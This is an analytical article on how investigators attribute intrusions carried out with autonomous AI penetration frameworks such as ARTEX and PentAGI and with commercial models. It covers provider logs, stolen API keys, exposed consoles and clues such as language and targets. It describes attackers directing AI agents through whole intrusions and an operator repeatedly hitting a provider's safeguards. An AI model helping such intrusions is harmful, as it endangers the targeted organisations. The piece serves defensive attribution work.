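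The FBI issued a notice about ARTEX on 13 November. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) reports that attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in ten sectors, from healthcare to defence, for every stage from reconnaissance to data theft. *FBI ARTEX Alert* (Todd) reports that both criminals and states use it. Copies of the original are circulating, as is a commercial version called ARTEX PRO.

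Attackers also use tools other than ARTEX. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes break-ins with a free framework called Cairn. Google saw Cairn and another framework, PentAGI, used against an American aerospace organisation and targets across Asia. Attackers had used CyberStrikeAI against FortiGate firewalls before TrendAI found it in the attacks on Japan.

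If a victim suspects 20 groups and the intruder's malware belongs to only one of them, the malware identifies the intruder, unless somebody planted it. If 12 of the 20 use the ARTEX framework, finding ARTEX leaves 12 suspects. The intruder could also be somebody not on the list, since Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) concludes that such frameworks lower the skill an attacker needs.

However, shared tools are easier to detect. If hundreds of attackers run one framework, a security company that learns to recognise it can protect its customers against all of them, at least until somebody alters their copy, whereas defenders have to study each group's custom malware separately. Attackers also leave the frameworks exposed. Researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles, the control pages from which users direct the agents, open to the public internet. Some of them must belong to legitimate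 testers, but investigators can use the exposed consoles as a starting point. TrustedSec adds that running such a framework creates its own attack surface.

In *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026), Amazon executives say that attackers can move quickly and blend in even when their tools leave known traces. Several of the ARTEX campaigns relied on stolen logins, and an intruder who signs in as an employee may not look suspicious until the framework starts running inside the network.

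### Prompts and logs at AI companies

When an attacker uses a commercial model, the model's provider can see the attacker's instructions, the language they are written in, the times of day when a person intervenes, and often the target and purpose of the attack. Investigators previously had less complete evidence. Mandiant had to infer APT1's working methods from traces in its victims' networks, and the FBI needed about 100 search warrants to connect Park with the accounts behind the Sony attack.

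Before Unit 42 shared its findings on the DeepSeek operator, OpenAI had already disabled an account that it believes belonged to the same campaign. The operator had kept making requests that OpenAI's safeguards refused. Attackers who do this draw attention to themselves, and unskilled attackers probably do it more often because they depend most on the model.

Anthropic knew a lot about GTG-10007, including one member's earlier internship and current job interviews, but it doesn't explain how it learned this. The students may have used the same assistant for private matters as for attacks, much as APT1's members checked Facebook through the servers they attacked from.

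How much of this evidence investigators can get depends on which model the attacker uses. The DeepSeek operator connected directly to DeepSeek's own service in China, so DeepSeek may hold full logs of the campaign, but investigators elsewhere may never see them. exploit_agent could use both outside services and local models. Local models leave no logs with any provider, so even complete provider logs might have shown only part of its work.

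Running a model locally moves the records to the attacker's own server but does not necessarily destroy them, because the agent still needs its instructions, its notes and a list of what it has tried. Investigators obtained the DeepSeek session logs and Vapor Panda's transcripts from such servers, but only because the attackers made mistakes. A commercial provider can read its records whenever its safeguards raise an alarm.

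Stolen API keys complicate attribution in a different way, because they point to their owner rather than the attacker. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for attacks that included a break-in at a French retail chain. An investigator who looked only at the account would have suspected the key's owner of the break-in.

Investigators can still track an attacker who uses stolen keys by the content of the requests. Stolen keys hid the activist GTG-50029's account, but Anthropic tracked the activist's targets, methods and language throughout the month the activist used them. A stolen key can also link two crimes. If someone attacks a retail chain with a key taken from an earlier victim, the attacker either broke into both or bought the key from whoever broke into the first. Stolen keys are sold often enough that investigators can't assume the attacker broke into both.

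### Sophistication as a clue

Anthropic claims that for investigators "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". One of its reasons is that public frameworks such as PentAGI now supply much of what GTG-1002 had to build in 2025.

GTG-10007 is the best evidence that the quality of an intrusion can mislead investigators about who is behind it. The group had an ongoing programme of research into security products, its own malware and reconnaissance of governments on several continents, which would once have made it look like an established state unit. Two of its members turned out to be undergraduates. The group may have had a state customer, but its work suggested a much larger and older organisation.

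But the attackers in the 2026 cases were not anonymous, and sophistication was not what identified them.

| Attacker | Clues | How far they led |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian language, an operator's online handle, Ukrainian targets, a match with published research on Midnight Blizzard | A Russian intelligence service |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese language, a university course, an internship | Two students, probably in Changsha |
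| GTG-50014's French-speaking operator | Three aliases, an exposed server, bot tokens | Aliases; Anthropic gives no name |
| The DeepSeek operator | Two aliases and a public GitHub project | A person in Zhuhai |
| exploit_agent's owner | Russian comments, French targets | Perhaps a Russian speaker |

These are the same kinds of clue that exposed attackers before AI agents. UglyGorilla's email address and Park's business accounts led to names, regardless of how good the attacks were. Similarly, the operator's public GitHub project, an automated feed of newly disclosed flaws, made it possible to connect the hacking with a place.

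An attack's sophistication was useful mainly for ruling out suspects. A victim who found a zero-day on its network could exclude teenagers and small-time criminals. Anthropic is right that investigators can no longer do this safely, since the activist used an undocumented flaw and the students' agents found several. Losing this method matters most at the start of an investigation, when there is little other evidence. The change also makes it easier for states to pass off their own attacks as the work of criminals.

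Some kinds of sophistication still help identify an attacker. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that state-backed attackers keep an edge in long, targeted operations. An attacker's resources may be a better guide to their identity than the skill they show. A person who draws on years of stolen material, as Vapor Panda's operator did, either works for an organisation that collected it or bought it from one.

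Automation also can't easily remove the clues in an attacker's choice of targets. GTG-20006's agents did most of the work, but people directed them at Ukrainian officials, drone makers and the networks of hotels where such people might stay. Few groups would want all of these. Targets can mislead investigators, since anyone can attack Ukraine, but a campaign kept up for months against people of interest to one government is hard to fake.

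Anthropic could use most of its clues because it saw the attackers' side of the conversation. The organisations they attacked had far less evidence. A company that finds ARTEX on its network, hundreds of commands a few seconds apart and a stolen employee login knows that an agent was there and roughly what it did. To identify the attacker, it needs records held by others, such as the hosting company, the exchange or the AI provider. Those records may not exist if the attacker ran a local model, paid with stolen money and never left a server open. In the exploit_agent case, Google had the server itself and still could not say who owned it.
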